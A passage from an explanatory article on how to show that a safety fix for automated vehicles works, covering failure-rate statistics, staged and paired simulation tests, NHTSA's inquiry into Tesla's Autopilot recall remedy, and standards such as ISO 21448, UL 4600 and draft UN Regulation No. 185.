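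The test can also reject fixes that work well. A fix that was exactly ten times better would still average three failures in 30,000 trips, so it would have only a 5% chance of completing them without one. Even a fix that was a hundred times better would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A single failure therefore doesn't prove that a fix is worthless. An operator could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but the test would then require about 47,000 heavy-rain trips.

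All of this assumes that failures are independent, but failures in a fleet running the same software can cluster, as Waymo's did on 18 May.

### Staging the danger

Most rainy trips teach the operator nothing about the fault, because no pedestrian with an umbrella steps out. Splitting the failure rate into two parts shows how to save effort:

failures per trip = dangerous situations per trip × failures per situation

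If the dangerous situation arises once in 100 heavy-rain trips, and the old software fails in one of every ten such situations, it fails on one heavy-rain trip in 1,000, which is the original rate. A tenfold improvement means failing in fewer than one situation in 100. By the 3/n rule, 300 staged crossings without a failure would show that improvement, whereas ordinary heavy-rain driving would take 30,000 trips without a failure.

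The saving depends on the staged crossings being as difficult as the real ones, and on the new software not changing how often the bus meets a pedestrian at a dangerous distance. A version that drives faster in rain could do better at every staged crossing and still have more of these encounters. The staged crossings also have to vary, because three hundred copies of one crossing would mostly repeat the same trial.

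Testing both versions on the same scenarios gives stronger evidence than testing each on a separate set of the same size. Suppose the old and new versions both drive the same 200 simulated crossings. Both fail in 10, only the old version fails in 20, and only the new one fails in 2. Only the 22 crossings where the results differ help show which version is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would happen about once in 8,000 tries. With separate sets of 200 crossings, a difference at least as large as 30 failures against 12 would happen about once in 300. The paired results also identify two crossings where only the new version failed, which the developer should examine before release.

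A simulator is useful only if it reproduces the cause of the failure. If it does, the old version should fail as often in simulation as it did on the road. If the old version had trouble with umbrellas on the road but handles them perfectly in simulation, the new version's perfect score is not evidence that the fix works. Track tests use real water, tyres and brakes, so they depend less on a model of the rain. But they are slow, and a dummy that always crosses at the same point is easier to handle than a person who hesitates.

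### NHTSA's inquiry into the Autopilot remedy

NHTSA has faced these problems with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and adjusts speed to traffic but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

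As a remedy, Tesla made the warnings to inattentive drivers larger on two models. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway, and it suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also gave drivers the option of switching Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk. With that option, accidentally overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably instead of continuing at speed with nobody steering.

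These changes target the cause, driver inattention and confusion, but drivers can still use Autopilot in most of the same places. A restriction would have blocked it on all roads other than highways.

On 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall, the agency opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in cars that already had it and the agency's own first tests. On the same occasion, NHTSA closed the original investigation. Its letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), divides 20 crashes with the remedy installed into three types:

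| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle, object or person ahead | 9 |
| Spun or slid on a road with little grip | 6 |
| Driver accidentally overrode the steering while cruise control stayed on | 5 |

Twenty crashes don't show that the remedy failed, because some would happen even with a good remedy and the count doesn't account for miles driven. NHTSA's other concerns were more specific. With the camera covered, its testers found no difference between the old and new versions in when the warnings began. The single-pull option, which directly addresses the third type of crash, was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving. Tesla had also released a separate update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, in which water lifts the tyres off the road, and the agency wanted to know why the recall didn't include it. Closer monitoring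 can help on a wet road by making drivers more attentive, but it doesn't improve the car's grip.

By January 2026, Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts every car that received the remedy, including those whose owners never switched on the single-pull option.

To measure the remedy's effect, NHTSA asked for weekly miles driven on Autopilot, listed separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for any predicted reduction in crashes. Comparing the two groups in the same weeks would remove seasonal effects, but owners who are slow to update their cars may also drive differently. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query, the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion, so it is still not established whether the remedy worked.

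### What standards and regulators require

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't pick out a pedestrian in spray. The standard's term for the circumstances that set off such a failure is "triggering conditions". Developers have to look for these conditions, change the system where the risk is too high, test the known dangerous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. Replaying the umbrella case tests a known scenario, while testing unseen variants of it is part of the search for unknown ones. Developers set their own acceptance criteria but must justify them.

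UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, centres on the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It doesn't prescribe road tests or pass marks. Once the vehicle is in service, developers must also track measures that would reveal a false assumption in the argument. If the vehicle is restricted from driving in heavy rain, an obvious measure would be how often it met heavy rain that the forecast had missed.

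The new United Nations rules similarly rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *UN automated driving regulation*, an outline by the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that makers must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data because no single method is sufficient. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require makers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime, which would include the time after an update.

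The UN rules come in two sets because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global technical regulation, which also calls for a safety case and for monitoring after deployment. The other set, draft UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval and was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. An official of the UN body told AFP it should take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

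This flexibility makes sense because a fixed list of tests would encourage developers to patch their systems just to pass those tests. But it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever reviews the safety case. The guidance on interpreting the rules was still under discussion in September 2026, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. That guidance would be a good place to require separate evidence for a patch, a repair and a restriction.

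### Delay and the limits of testing

Developers can fairly object that all this testing delays fixes that save lives. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 heavy-rain trips a day and fails in one of them. Delaying a fix that prevents 90% of these failures by 30 days would allow 27 avoidable failures.

Most of the procedure is fast, however. Replays, paired simulation and a few days on a track can come before release, and only the 30,000 trips must come after it. The company can install the update before then, but it should not say that the problem is fixed until those trips support the claim. In the meantime, a restriction can reduce the danger. If the company first installs the update on a randomly chosen half of the fleet, the other half provides a fair comparison in the same weather.

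Restrictions can also cause harm, because cancelling minibuses that are safer than human drivers even in heavy rain could put passengers into more dangerous cars. That is a good argument for a narrow restriction, and sometimes for none, but it depends on the minibuses' record in heavy rain rather than their overall average.

No finite test can cover every condition, and the limit from the 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those in the sample. Good evidence about what caused the failures can support a somewhat broader conclusion. If engineers show that water on the lens caused the misses, and that a new wiper keeps the lens clear, they have a reason to expect better detection of people who weren't in any test.

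The cause is often harder to establish in a large trained network. If the developer knows only that retraining made the misses rarer, it has little basis for claims beyond the tested range, such as "We have fixed the rain problem." It could still say that the bus now detects people with umbrellas in rain of up to 30 millimetres an hour in two named cities, and stop the service in heavier rain.
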